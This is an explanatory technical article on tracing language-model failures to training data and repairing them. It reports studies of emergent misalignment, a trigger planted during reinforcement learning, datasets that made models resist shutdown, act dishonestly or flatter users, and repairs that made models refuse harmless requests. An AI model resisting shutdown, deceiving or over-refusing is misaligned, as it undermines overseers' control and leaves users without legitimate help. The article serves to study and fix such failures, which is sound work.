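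Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty. TURF searched only the supervised fine-tuning data, although the researchers observed the failures in the final model, after DPO and reinforcement learning. They compared checkpoints for a few patterns and found that later training sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened a pattern, but generally did not remove it. They call this evidence preliminary, and their retraining experiments left out the full reinforcement learning pipeline.

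Gradient methods don't yet fill this gap. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a hidden trigger during reinforcement learning and tested whether attribution could locate its source. A control that used only gradient size reproduced most of the apparent success in finding the responsible training steps.

### Influence scores for groups

Influence functions can also score a whole group of examples, which is closer to what many developers want than individual scores. A group's score is usually the sum of its members' scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that these sums can be useful for large, coherent groups, but tend to underestimate the group's real effect and can be far off.

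The earlier example with the points 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how this happens. Removing both the 1 and the 2 moves the mean from 4 to 6.5, so the loss on the test point at 2 rises by about 8.1. The separate estimates for the two points, 1.5 and 1.0, add up to only 2.5.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the curvature of the target behaviour:

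effect of removing the group ≈ sum of the separate estimates + ½ Δᵀ H_f Δ

Here Δ is the estimated shift in the parameters from removing the whole group, and H_f is the Hessian of the target behaviour. In the example, Δ is 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25 and H_f is 1, so the extra term is about 0.8 and the estimate rises to 3.3. Most of the remaining error comes from Δ, which still relies on the curvature of the full dataset.

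The extra term compares every pair of examples in the group, so it can account for examples that push the model in the same direction. On each of six combinations of small models and datasets, it brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67. The largest of these models was a small image classifier. For an 8-billion-parameter language model, Heo and colleagues tested only whether the method selects good training data, so we don't know how accurately it predicts the effect of removing a faulty group from the training data of a model that size.

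The group still has to be defined, and *Concept Influence* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable themes. The researchers added up the influence of all training examples that shared a theme, removed the most influential themes and retrained the model. Removing the themes ranked highest by Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more than removing those ranked highest by standard influence functions. But this is an imprecise way to remove data, because the top fifth of the themes covered about 70% of the training examples.

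Themes also don't capture the kind of link TURF looks for. In Tülu 3, the problem was formal prompts paired with code, and neither was a problem alone. TURF can describe such a pairing in words but doesn't estimate its effect on the model, while influence scores do estimate the effect but may not explain it to the developer. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential fifth of their bad career advice examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 45% to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth instead raised the rate from 45% to almost 55%. An example's length and training loss predicted little of this, and a classifier for harmful text captured only part of it.

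Before retraining the model, a developer could use TURF to propose a group and influence scores to estimate whether that group contributes to the failure. None of these papers tests that combination.

### Looking for patterns before training

The same kind of search can also predict what a model will learn from a dataset. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied the preference pairs that DPO trains on. They grouped similar prompts and looked for features that were more common in the accepted responses. They then compared each group with the rest of the dataset, a baseline that TURF's hit count lacks.

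Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open preference dataset. Predictions about response features in general explained about 90% of the variation in how much those features changed. Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt, which are closer to Tülu 3's faults, explained 58%. The researchers suggest that many of these prompt groups are too small to have a noticeable effect, often only about 0.1% of the data. The method still correctly predicted some narrow changes, such as more flattering answers to users with speculative physics theories.

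A search like this can find behaviours that nobody would think to test for. For example, Ai2 reports that preference training made its model more willing to comply with a group of prompts for fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

### Patterns that readers cannot see

Both TURF and a human reader depend on the data containing some recognisable sign of the fault. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (November 2026) show in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that this sign can be missing. They cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a side effect discovered only after deployment.

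To study such cases, they built an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown and acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

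Machine learning researchers then read some of the datasets and picked the behaviour they thought each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours and any of them counted as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%. When only the intended behaviour counted, the participants scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. When the model picked a correct behaviour other than the intended one, it was usually "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused.

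This is a problem for TURF's third step, which looks for training responses that resemble the fault. If a model learned to act distressed from responses without any distress in them, the 1,000 nearest matches would probably come from other data. Even if a method found the right examples, a developer might not be able to see what connects them to the failure.

*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to stop a fine-tuned OLMo model from saying "Your feelings are valid" by filtering its training data. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% of documents that attribution methods ranked highest did not make the model say the phrase less often. Training on a narrow part of the data could also reproduce most of the model's general assistant-like behaviours,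 so a behaviour may not depend on the examples that display it.

It is still unclear how common such hidden effects are in real post-training. The datasets from Ye and colleagues are small and synthetic, their effects are often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets also produced their effect in all five other models tested, so many of the effects aren't specific to one model.

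The collection from Ye and colleagues could be used to test attribution methods, though they did not do so themselves. A developer could mix one of the datasets into a larger training set, confirm that the side effect still appears, and check whether TURF or an influence method finds the 150 examples that cause it.

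## Changing the data and retraining

A ranked list of examples, or a pattern such as Tülu 3's formal coding prompts, suggests a possible cause of a failure. The developer can test it most directly by changing the suspected data, retraining the model and checking whether the failure becomes rarer. If it does, the retrained model can often replace the faulty one. But removing some examples may show that they contributed to the failure while leaving most of it in place, and adding good examples may fix the failure without showing what caused it.

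### The filter-and-retrain test

To test an attribution method's results, developers usually remove the examples it ranks highest and repeat the suspected training stage from its starting checkpoint. A single retrained model is weak evidence, because removing any data makes the dataset smaller, and some failures become rarer with less training. Developers therefore need to train several other models in the same way for comparison.

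| Data removed | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How common the failure is under this training setup |
| The highest-ranked examples | Whether the failure becomes rarer |
| As many random examples | Whether the ranking does better than simply training on less data |
| The lowest-ranked examples | Whether the ranking points in the right direction |
| As many examples chosen by a simple classifier | Whether attribution finds more than an obvious filter does |

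Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose a developer judges 440 answers from each model, and 45% of them show the failure. If the answers are independent, the difference in failure rate between two such models has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so a drop of five points could easily be due to chance. With twelve models on each side, the standard error falls to about one point. Differences between training runs add to this uncertainty.

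The developer should measure the failure on the prompts held back from the attribution target. They should also test other abilities, because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing every request. A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, which may explain the result. Repeating some of the remaining examples tests this by keeping the number of steps constant.

### A worked case

Paulo and colleagues ran this test on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. They took the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, which gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time, and trained it for one pass over 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time to questions such as how to put out burning oil or what it would do as ruler of the world.

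They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with the simpler cosine similarity of gradients, which did almost as well. They trained twelve models for each filtering condition, one for every combination of four random starting points and three orderings of the data. The simple classifier was WildGuard, which detects harmful requests and responses. It labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence score.

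| 20% of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | Barely changed |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Repeating data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference to the influence results.

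### Why the drop was so small

The misalignment rate differed by almost 15 points depending on which fifth of the bad advice the researchers removed, and the difference was in the direction that the scores predicted. This is good evidence for the ranking, because the choice would not have mattered if all the bad advice contributed equally. However, removing the most influential fifth did little to repair the model. Training had raised the misalignment rate by at least 40 points, and the removal undid about five of them.

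This is because the remaining data still contained 4,720 examples of bad advice, far more than are needed to cause the problem. Training on a random 5% of the dataset, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. When so many examples teach the same lesson, the remaining examples can largely make up for the loss of any one group.

Differences between the examples are much clearer when the model trains on only a small share of them. Training on the most misleading 5% gave a rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% gave only 20%. Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranked data into ten equal parts and trained on each separately. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential part raised the rate by about 20 points and the least influential part lowered it by about 20. The rate did not fall at every step, but it trended downward across the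 whole ranking, so the scores were informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

Even the least influential examples were harmful, since a model trained on them alone still became misaligned. They were probably milder than the rest and diluted the worst advice when the model trained on both, which would explain why removing them made the full model worse. Part of the difference also comes from how well the models learned the bad advice itself. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad answers about careers from about 95% to just under 80%, so the ranking does not isolate the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

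In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sound and harmful versions of datasets of medical, legal and security advice. Models trained on the harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for the sound versions. Someone who knows that a dataset consists of bad advice should therefore replace or discard all of it. Ranking examples by attribution score is more useful for finding the worst ones, or when good and bad data are mixed.

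### When a classifier is enough

Paulo and colleagues tested such a mixture, with equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). EK-FAC, an attribution method, scored 0.917. Despite this gap, training only on the fifth of the data that either method ranked safest produced no misalignment.

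When they instead removed the fifth of the data that each method ranked worst, using EK-FAC's ranking left slightly less misalignment, even though about 4% of the examples removed were good advice. The method that best recognises bad advice is therefore not necessarily the one whose removals help most. A developer who can remove everything the classifier flags has little reason to compute gradients, but one who can remove only part of the data may get slightly better results from influence scores.

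The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, on a similar mixture of harmful and harmless data, a language model acting as a judge did best and a probe came second. The post then applied the same methods to the general habits that OLMo acquires in supervised fine-tuning. For most habits, no method did better than random removal. A method's success on planted bad data is therefore weak evidence that it will repair a failure whose source is unknown.

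If removing the highest-ranked examples doesn't remove a behaviour, the ranking may be wrong, other examples may teach the same behaviour, or the model may have learned it at an earlier stage. Training on a narrow slice of the data can help distinguish these explanations. Training OLMo on coding problems alone brought out most of the habits, so it is unlikely that a small set of documents was responsible for them.

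### Scores that do not transfer

The most influential examples differ between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For every model, removing the most influential fifth left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, although the gap was often smaller than for OLMo.

They then filtered OLMo's training data with scores computed on other models. This usually worked, but less well than filtering with OLMo's own scores. For advice about cars, the rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance in training explains only part of the disagreement. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from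 different families. A developer should therefore compute the scores on the model that needs repair, and treat scores from a substitute as a rough guide.

### What made the examples influential

The texts offer some clues. In one of the ten most influential examples, the advice to a person returning to work is to claim they spent the gap undercover for an intelligence agency. In another, the advice to a would-be programmer is to learn outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. In one of the ten least influential, an experienced engineer asks for an advanced course and gets a recommendation for a beginners' one.

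Paulo and colleagues suspected that an example's influence might depend on how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the answer sounded. They had a language model rate every example on each of these qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence scores. The researchers concluded that they had no convincing explanation for why some examples were more influential.

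If the developer knew what quality the examples shared, they could write a rule to keep similar examples out of future datasets. Without such a rule, they have to score each new dataset, and may have to score the data again for each new model.

### Training on the suspected data

Removing data tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while training on the suspected data alone tests whether that data is enough to produce the behaviour. The second test is especially useful for a rare failure, because removal can lower the failure's rate only slightly. In the insecure-code experiment in *Concept Influence*, a model trained on the whole mixed dataset scored only about 1 out of 100 for "evil". Training on just the most influential examples gave scores about ten times as high.

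Vetter and colleagues used this kind of test to study where emergent misalignment comes from. An existing explanation is that pretraining gives a model internal features for various personas, and that narrow fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the villainous ones. The researchers looked for features that were more active in models trained on harmful advice than in models trained on sound advice. They then strengthened each of these features in a model trained on sound advice to confirm which ones could cause misalignment.

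Next, the researchers looked for text that activated these features. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they searched a million web documents from an open corpus that probably resembles it. The documents that activated the features most included stories about villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and mocking opinion pieces. For three features, they kept the thousand documents that a language model rated most suitable and paired each with an invented user request. In one version of this dataset, a model tidied the human-written text but kept its content and tone. In another, the model used each document only as a starting point for a new request and answer.

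| Fine-tuning data for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| New pairs based on the same documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Harmful medical advice, for comparison | 35.00% | 5.42% |

Training on the human-written text mostly made the model incoherent, and no setting produced clear misalignment in any of the three models tested. Training on the model-written pairs did produce it, even when the pairs were based on documents selected using another model's feature. The subject of the pairs also mattered. Gemma 3's misalignment rate was only 3.96% with pairs based on random web documents, and across all comparable runs the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with random ones.

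So finding text that matched a feature was not enough to find text that produced the behaviour. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the raw documents for 23 features, and 21 of those features became more active. A developer who measured only the features might have concluded that the attribution was right.

It is unclear why the model-written pairs were effective. They looked more like a normal exchange with an assistant, but they also had the phrasing of model-generated text, and the experiment did not separate these two factors. The result also does not rule out the web documents as a cause. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a thousand of them is very different from including such text in pretraining, where it may have formed the features in the first place. Testing that would require changing the pretraining data, which the researchers did not have the resources to do. They also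 used a single random seed throughout, so small differences between individual runs are weak evidence.

### Choosing a repair

Once the evidence points to some of the data, the developer can do more than delete it.

| Repair | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove examples | A ranking or rule that finds them | Useful data disappears, or other examples teach the same fault |
| Correct labels or answers | A right version of each example | The model overcorrects |
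| Add examples | A good idea of what is missing | The fault survives in cases the new data does not cover |
| Change weights | Scores or group labels | The effect is small or unpredictable |
| Adjust the trained model | Access to its weights or internal activity | The faulty data stays and affects the next model |

Correcting the mislabelled triangle problem is clearly better than deleting it, because deletion would remove a useful exercise. For most failures, the best change to the data is less obvious.

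### Removing examples

Removing training examples worked well for image classifiers before researchers tried it on current language models. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues studied a classifier that judged whether a person in a photo was young or old. Old men and young women made up 40,000 of the 50,000 training photos, and the classifier learned to rely on gender. Its accuracy was only 56.7% on the group where it did worst.

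D3M used TRAK to estimate how each training photo affected the groups on which the classifier did badly. It removed every photo with a harmful score, about 10,000, and retraining raised accuracy in the worst group to 75.6%. Deleting random photos until all the groups were the same size removed 30,000, and accuracy in the worst group reached only 68.5%.

Jain and colleagues also looked for a pattern among the harmful photos. Five categories stood out, including people labelled "young" who had grey hair. Removing all the photos in these categories gave an accuracy of 68.4%, so choosing which photos to remove by their individual scores worked better. The categories were still informative, because many of their photos had wrong labels. Correcting those labels might have worked even better, but the researchers did not test this.

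The developer also has to decide how many examples to remove. D3M removes every example with a harmful score, which turned out to be slightly more than the best number. Trying several cut-offs and comparing them on validation data is more accurate, but each cut-off requires another training run, and the final result needs fresh test data.

Goodfire removed 30,000 preference pairs from OLMo 2 7B's training data, which cut harmful responses by 63%. This was a realistic test for language models because nobody had planted the fault. The probe that ranked the pairs did better at that number of removals than a language-model judge or LESS, the gradient method. The judge and LESS did better than the probe at the smallest number the researchers tried.

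Once trained, the probe ranked the whole dataset for about $30 of computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. Removing the data did not noticeably reduce the model's mathematical ability or how well it followed instructions, but the model became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

A coarser filter worked even better. Twenty language models had written the responses in the preference data. Goodfire counted how often each model's accepted responses appeared near the top of the ranking, then dropped every pair that included a response from any of the four models with the highest counts. This cut harmful responses by 84% without a significant change in mathematical ability. But it probably removed much more data than the first experiment, which dropped 8% of the pairs. If all twenty models had contributed equally, this rule would drop about 37%. The different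 ranking methods also picked different sets of four models, so the result does not firmly establish which models' responses caused the harmful behavior.

Gains can be smaller when the aim is general accuracy. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) modelled a behaviour as a weighted sum of interpretable features and estimated how each fine-tuning example changed it. Retraining without the examples they flagged raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all of them.

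### Correcting labels and answers

Many of the pairs that Goodfire's probe ranked highest looked mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. A language model had graded the responses against a rubric to choose which to accept, and it may have given too much credit for following instructions.

Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 78%, compared with 63% for removing the pairs. Swapping worked better because it trains the model to refuse, while removal only stops training it to comply. Swapping also slightly reduced mathematical ability, with a larger drop when more pairs were swapped, and again slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

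Swapping labels is weaker evidence about the cause, because training on refusals could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs did not contribute to the failure. A control that makes the same correction to randomly chosen examples shows how much the choice of examples mattered.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning data by its influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They changed 2.5% of the data by deleting examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and rewriting the responses.

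Deletion and doubling had weak effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to encourage answers made them abstain less. Both effects were much larger than the effects of rewriting random examples. Abstention increased mostly on unanswerable questions of the kinds used to define the target, so the models had not simply learned to decline everything.

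The researchers then applied the method to OLMo 2 7B's refusals of harmful requests. WJB-Harmful consists of harmful requests, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. In the table, a higher score is better on both tests.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | WJB-Harmful | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Delete examples predicted to weaken refusal | 0.784 | 0.516 |
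| Double the weight of examples predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite examples predicted to weaken refusal | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite examples predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.880 | 0.252 |

The repair that worked best on the harmful requests also halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing too much, probably because their target covered safety too broadly. That may not be the whole explanation, because rewriting the same examples to encourage compliance also lowered the score to 0.252, even though a more compliant model should refuse fewer harmless requests. Whatever the cause, a developer who measured only the harmful requests would have missed a serious side effect.

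Given these results, an example that has little effect when deleted can still be a good place to teach the model something else, but that doesn't mean it caused the original failure. In the abstention experiment, many examples at both ends of the ranking involved unanswerable questions, which may simply make them good places to teach abstention.

Deletion did better in the other experiments, but under different conditions. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of a broad fine-tuning set, while Goodfire removed 8% of a preference set in which many pairs directly rewarded the failure. Small, scattered deletions are unlikely to change a behaviour that much of the remaining data still supports.

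### Adding and reweighting data

Adding examples is the natural fix when the model has seen too few examples of a situation, as with Koh and Liang's hospital data, which had too few children. Adding examples also made Tülu 3 less likely to deny real inventions.

New data may also counteract bad examples that the developer wants to keep, but this is harder. Kaczér and colleagues (2026), cited by Paulo and colleagues, tried several defences against emergent misalignment during training, including mixing in selected safe examples. None fully prevented the broader misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow task perfectly.

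Reweighting keeps all the data but changes how much each example counts. It can work well when the problem is an imbalance between known groups. In the photo experiment, sampling every group equally raised accuracy in the worst group to 75.6%, the same as D3M. But this required group labels for every training photo, while D3M needed them only for a small validation set. Luo and colleagues got weak results from doubling weights, which suggests more caution is needed when influence scores are the only guide.

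### Adjusting the trained model

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried to remove the influence of bad data from the trained model. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) treats finding harmful examples and erasing what the model learned from them as two parts of one problem. Its method draws on Bayesian continual learning, which updates a probability distribution over a model's parameters as data arrives.

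Bayes' rule shows how this can run in reverse. Let D be all the training data, C the harmful examples, and θ the parameters. If the examples are independent given the parameters, then

p(θ | D without C) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(C | θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is high for parameters that fit the full dataset. Dividing by the second favours parameters that make the harmful examples less likely. In practice, the repair raises the model's loss on those examples while keeping the parameters close to values that fit the rest of the data. Both parts have to be approximated for a neural network, so the result only estimates what retraining would give. Tanno and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones at identifying harmful data and at fixing failures in a way that generalised.

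Another option is steering, which changes the model's internal activity whenever it runs but leaves its weights alone. Vetter and colleagues steered their misaligned models by weakening features that had caused misalignment or strengthening safety-related ones that the harmful training had suppressed. Strengthening a feature for the assistant's role lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. For Gemma 2 9B, steering a feature for polite uncertainty lowered the rate from 27.5% to 1.3%.

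These reductions are much larger than the five points that Paulo and colleagues achieved by removing a fifth of their data, though the two studies used different models, data and tests. Steering was less dependable on models trained on harmful security advice, and it did not reduce the number of incoherent answers. The feature that was best at causing misalignment was not always good at suppressing it. Steering can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin, so its success does not show which training examples caused the behaviour.

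Goodfire proposes adjusting what a model learns about particular concepts during training, which could avoid repeated guessing and retraining.

### A repair in production

Commercial developers often have to combine several repairs, because the next model may already be in training when they find the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins.

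The company compared responses to the same tasks during reinforcement learning and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy personality. Many examples containing them had also entered the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. When developers reuse a model's responses as training examples, a habit rewarded in one stage can return in another, so removing only the reward or only the examples might not have been enough to stop it.

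OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. A simple word filter needs care because most mentions of frogs, unlike those of raccoons and pigeons, turned out to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to avoid such creatures to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex. The account does not compare models trained with and without each change, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

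## How attributions mislead

Retraining is the best check on an attribution, but developers can't always retrain, so they need other ways to judge a list of influential examples before acting on it. The list may contain data that only resembles the cause. The order may be due to chance in training. The formula may describe a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. When several examples have the same effect, each can get a low score because removing it alone would change little.

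### Related data that may not be responsible

To measure how often a method returns merely related data, researchers need to already know which training data gave a model some ability. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences were presumably the source, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

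The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They compared plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, with BM25 as a baseline. Each method ranked about five million sentences by how strongly each one favoured a correct test sentence over an incorrect one. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the property, for the models trained on the most data.

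| Property | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
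| Facts, openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% | Lower |

BM25 scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns, presumably because the test sentences differ in a single word and that word is enough for a keyword search. The same contrast lowered its score on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country names, so any mention of France scores about as well as a sentence about both Paris and France. BM25 did much better when it ranked by the correct sentence alone, so its low score here doesn't mean that keyword search is bad at finding facts.

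K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The researchers trained with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary by chance.

### Partly relevant data can still be a cause

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% named both. A few stated the right relation but for different entities, such as "capital of" with another country.

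Some of the attributions outside the 19% may not be errors, because a model's answer depends partly on how readily it produces a name in general. Suppose a model has learned little about an obscure French writer and gives the birthplace as Paris rather than Lyon, because Paris appears more often in its training data. Sentences about Paris caused that answer, even though none of them mentions the writer.

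The retraining results fit this explanation. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both entities. For less common entities, they also removed sentences that named only one. Accuracy on facts with reasonable support in the data fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the openly licensed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. These percentages imply that the full models had learned about 113 facts from the openly licensed text and 660 from Wikipedia. The filtered models lost 52 and 261 of these, so more than half survived, though the filter probably missed some sentences that used unusual names. Sindlinger and colleagues traced only the lost facts.

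Chang and colleagues found a similar mixture in their 8-billion-parameter model, and some evidence that it mattered. One training step on a sentence that states the fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52 percentage points on average. A step on one of TrackStar's top ten sentences raised it by 0.90 points, and a step on one of BM25's top ten raised it by 0.41. However, this test favours gradient methods because it measures which sentences would still change the finished model, not which ones taught it the fact.

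In one case, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Guessing makes debugging especially difficult, because a developer who looks for a false statement to delete may find none. Of the 1,592 wrong answers that the researchers traced, only 28.5% had a passage among the top ten that supported the answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as placing Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the benchmark expected Australia. Far more of the passages matched only part of the claim.

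Other results were plainly irrelevant. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a gaming podcast. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages contained many repetitions of the phrase "only available in English" about an entry. Long, repetitive text can rank high because its gradient adds up over every token. In the simplest version of the method, scaling all gradients to the same magnitude raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266.

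A developer can sort the returned examples into those that state the faulty content, those that share part of it, and those with no visible link, then run the filter-and-retrain test on each group. Sindlinger and colleagues did not run this test on their partly relevant sentences, so the 66% could include both real causes and false leads. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* ran a version of the test for grammar and found that indirectly related sentences affected the model.

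### Earlier work on tracing facts

Keyword search has been hard to beat at tracing facts to training data since researchers first measured it. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know. BM25, a keyword search method, found the source of those facts better than TracIn or a comparison of embeddings did.

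*FASTTRACK* (2024) examined how both kinds of method fail. For a query about a network that reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25 returned a sentence about a franchise that had sold more than 26 million units. BM25's precision and recall also dropped sharply on paraphrased text. TracIn missed examples that supported the fact but put the question differently, probably because examples with the same missing word have similar gradients regardless of their other content.

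The question remains open for larger models. Ruis and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases. All these tests count a result as right if it states the fact, so they are better at testing whether a document supports the fact than whether it caused the model's output. A low score is a good reason to run BM25 as well, but it doesn't prove that the attribution is wrong.

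### When chance decides the ranking

Random variation between training runs can easily hide one example's effect. Suppose removing an example raises the loss on a bad answer by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one run with the example and one without it has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 200 runs of each kind. If removing a group of ten examples raised the loss by 0.1, two runs of each kind would give the same relative precision.

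Nguyen and colleagues measured this for small image classifiers. They trained ten models with each example and ten without it, took the last five checkpoints of every run, and tested whether the difference in loss was large relative to the variation between models. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the example had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

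| Classifier and training data | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 150 handwritten digits | Starting parameters | 0.33 |
| Small network, 150 handwritten digits | Batch order | 0.03 |
| Small network, 500 colour photos | Starting parameters | 0.69 |
| Small network, 500 colour photos | Batch order | 0.49 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA, 150 handwritten digits | Batch order | 0.79 |

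The starting parameters added more noise than the batch order did, but for the vision transformer, batch order alone was enough to obscure the attributions for most examples. Fine-tuning may therefore have the same problem, even though every run starts from the same checkpoint.

A stable score can be misleading too. On the digits with varying starting parameters, Grad-Cos scores had an average p-value of 0.003, while the average for the real effects they estimate was 0.33. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident. So even fairly repeatable scores, like those Paulo and colleagues got from different fine-tuning runs of OLMo, don't show that removing the single top example would have a repeatable effect.

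In the same digit experiment, none of the gradient methods' average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. The scores did correlate with the effect of one extra training step on the example, which is essentially the test Chang and colleagues used.

### Attribution across many training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues see the same difficulty but conclude, more hopefully, that leave-one-out attribution is noisy but not broken. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the spread of retrained models only slightly, so a method could predict that spread correctly while its predictions still correlate poorly with results from a handful of those models. This may partly explain the poor correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found, since their reference effects were noisy averages.

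The developer first trains several models on the full data. For each model, an influence function estimates what the parameters would have been without the example. The developer then compares the models' predictions before and after this shift to estimate how their average, variance or whole distribution would change. This requires several full training runs, but no separate runs for each example.

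These measures can pick out different data. In a simple regression, removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the prediction far more uncertain. On handwritten digits, the method also found images whose removal would make the model's output vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed this. A developer whose model fails in only some runs might want to find such examples.

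Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions approach the result of differentiating through the whole training run if training continues long enough with shrinking steps. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum, which removes one old objection to using influence functions on neural networks. But it does require other conditions, and the experiments involved only small networks.

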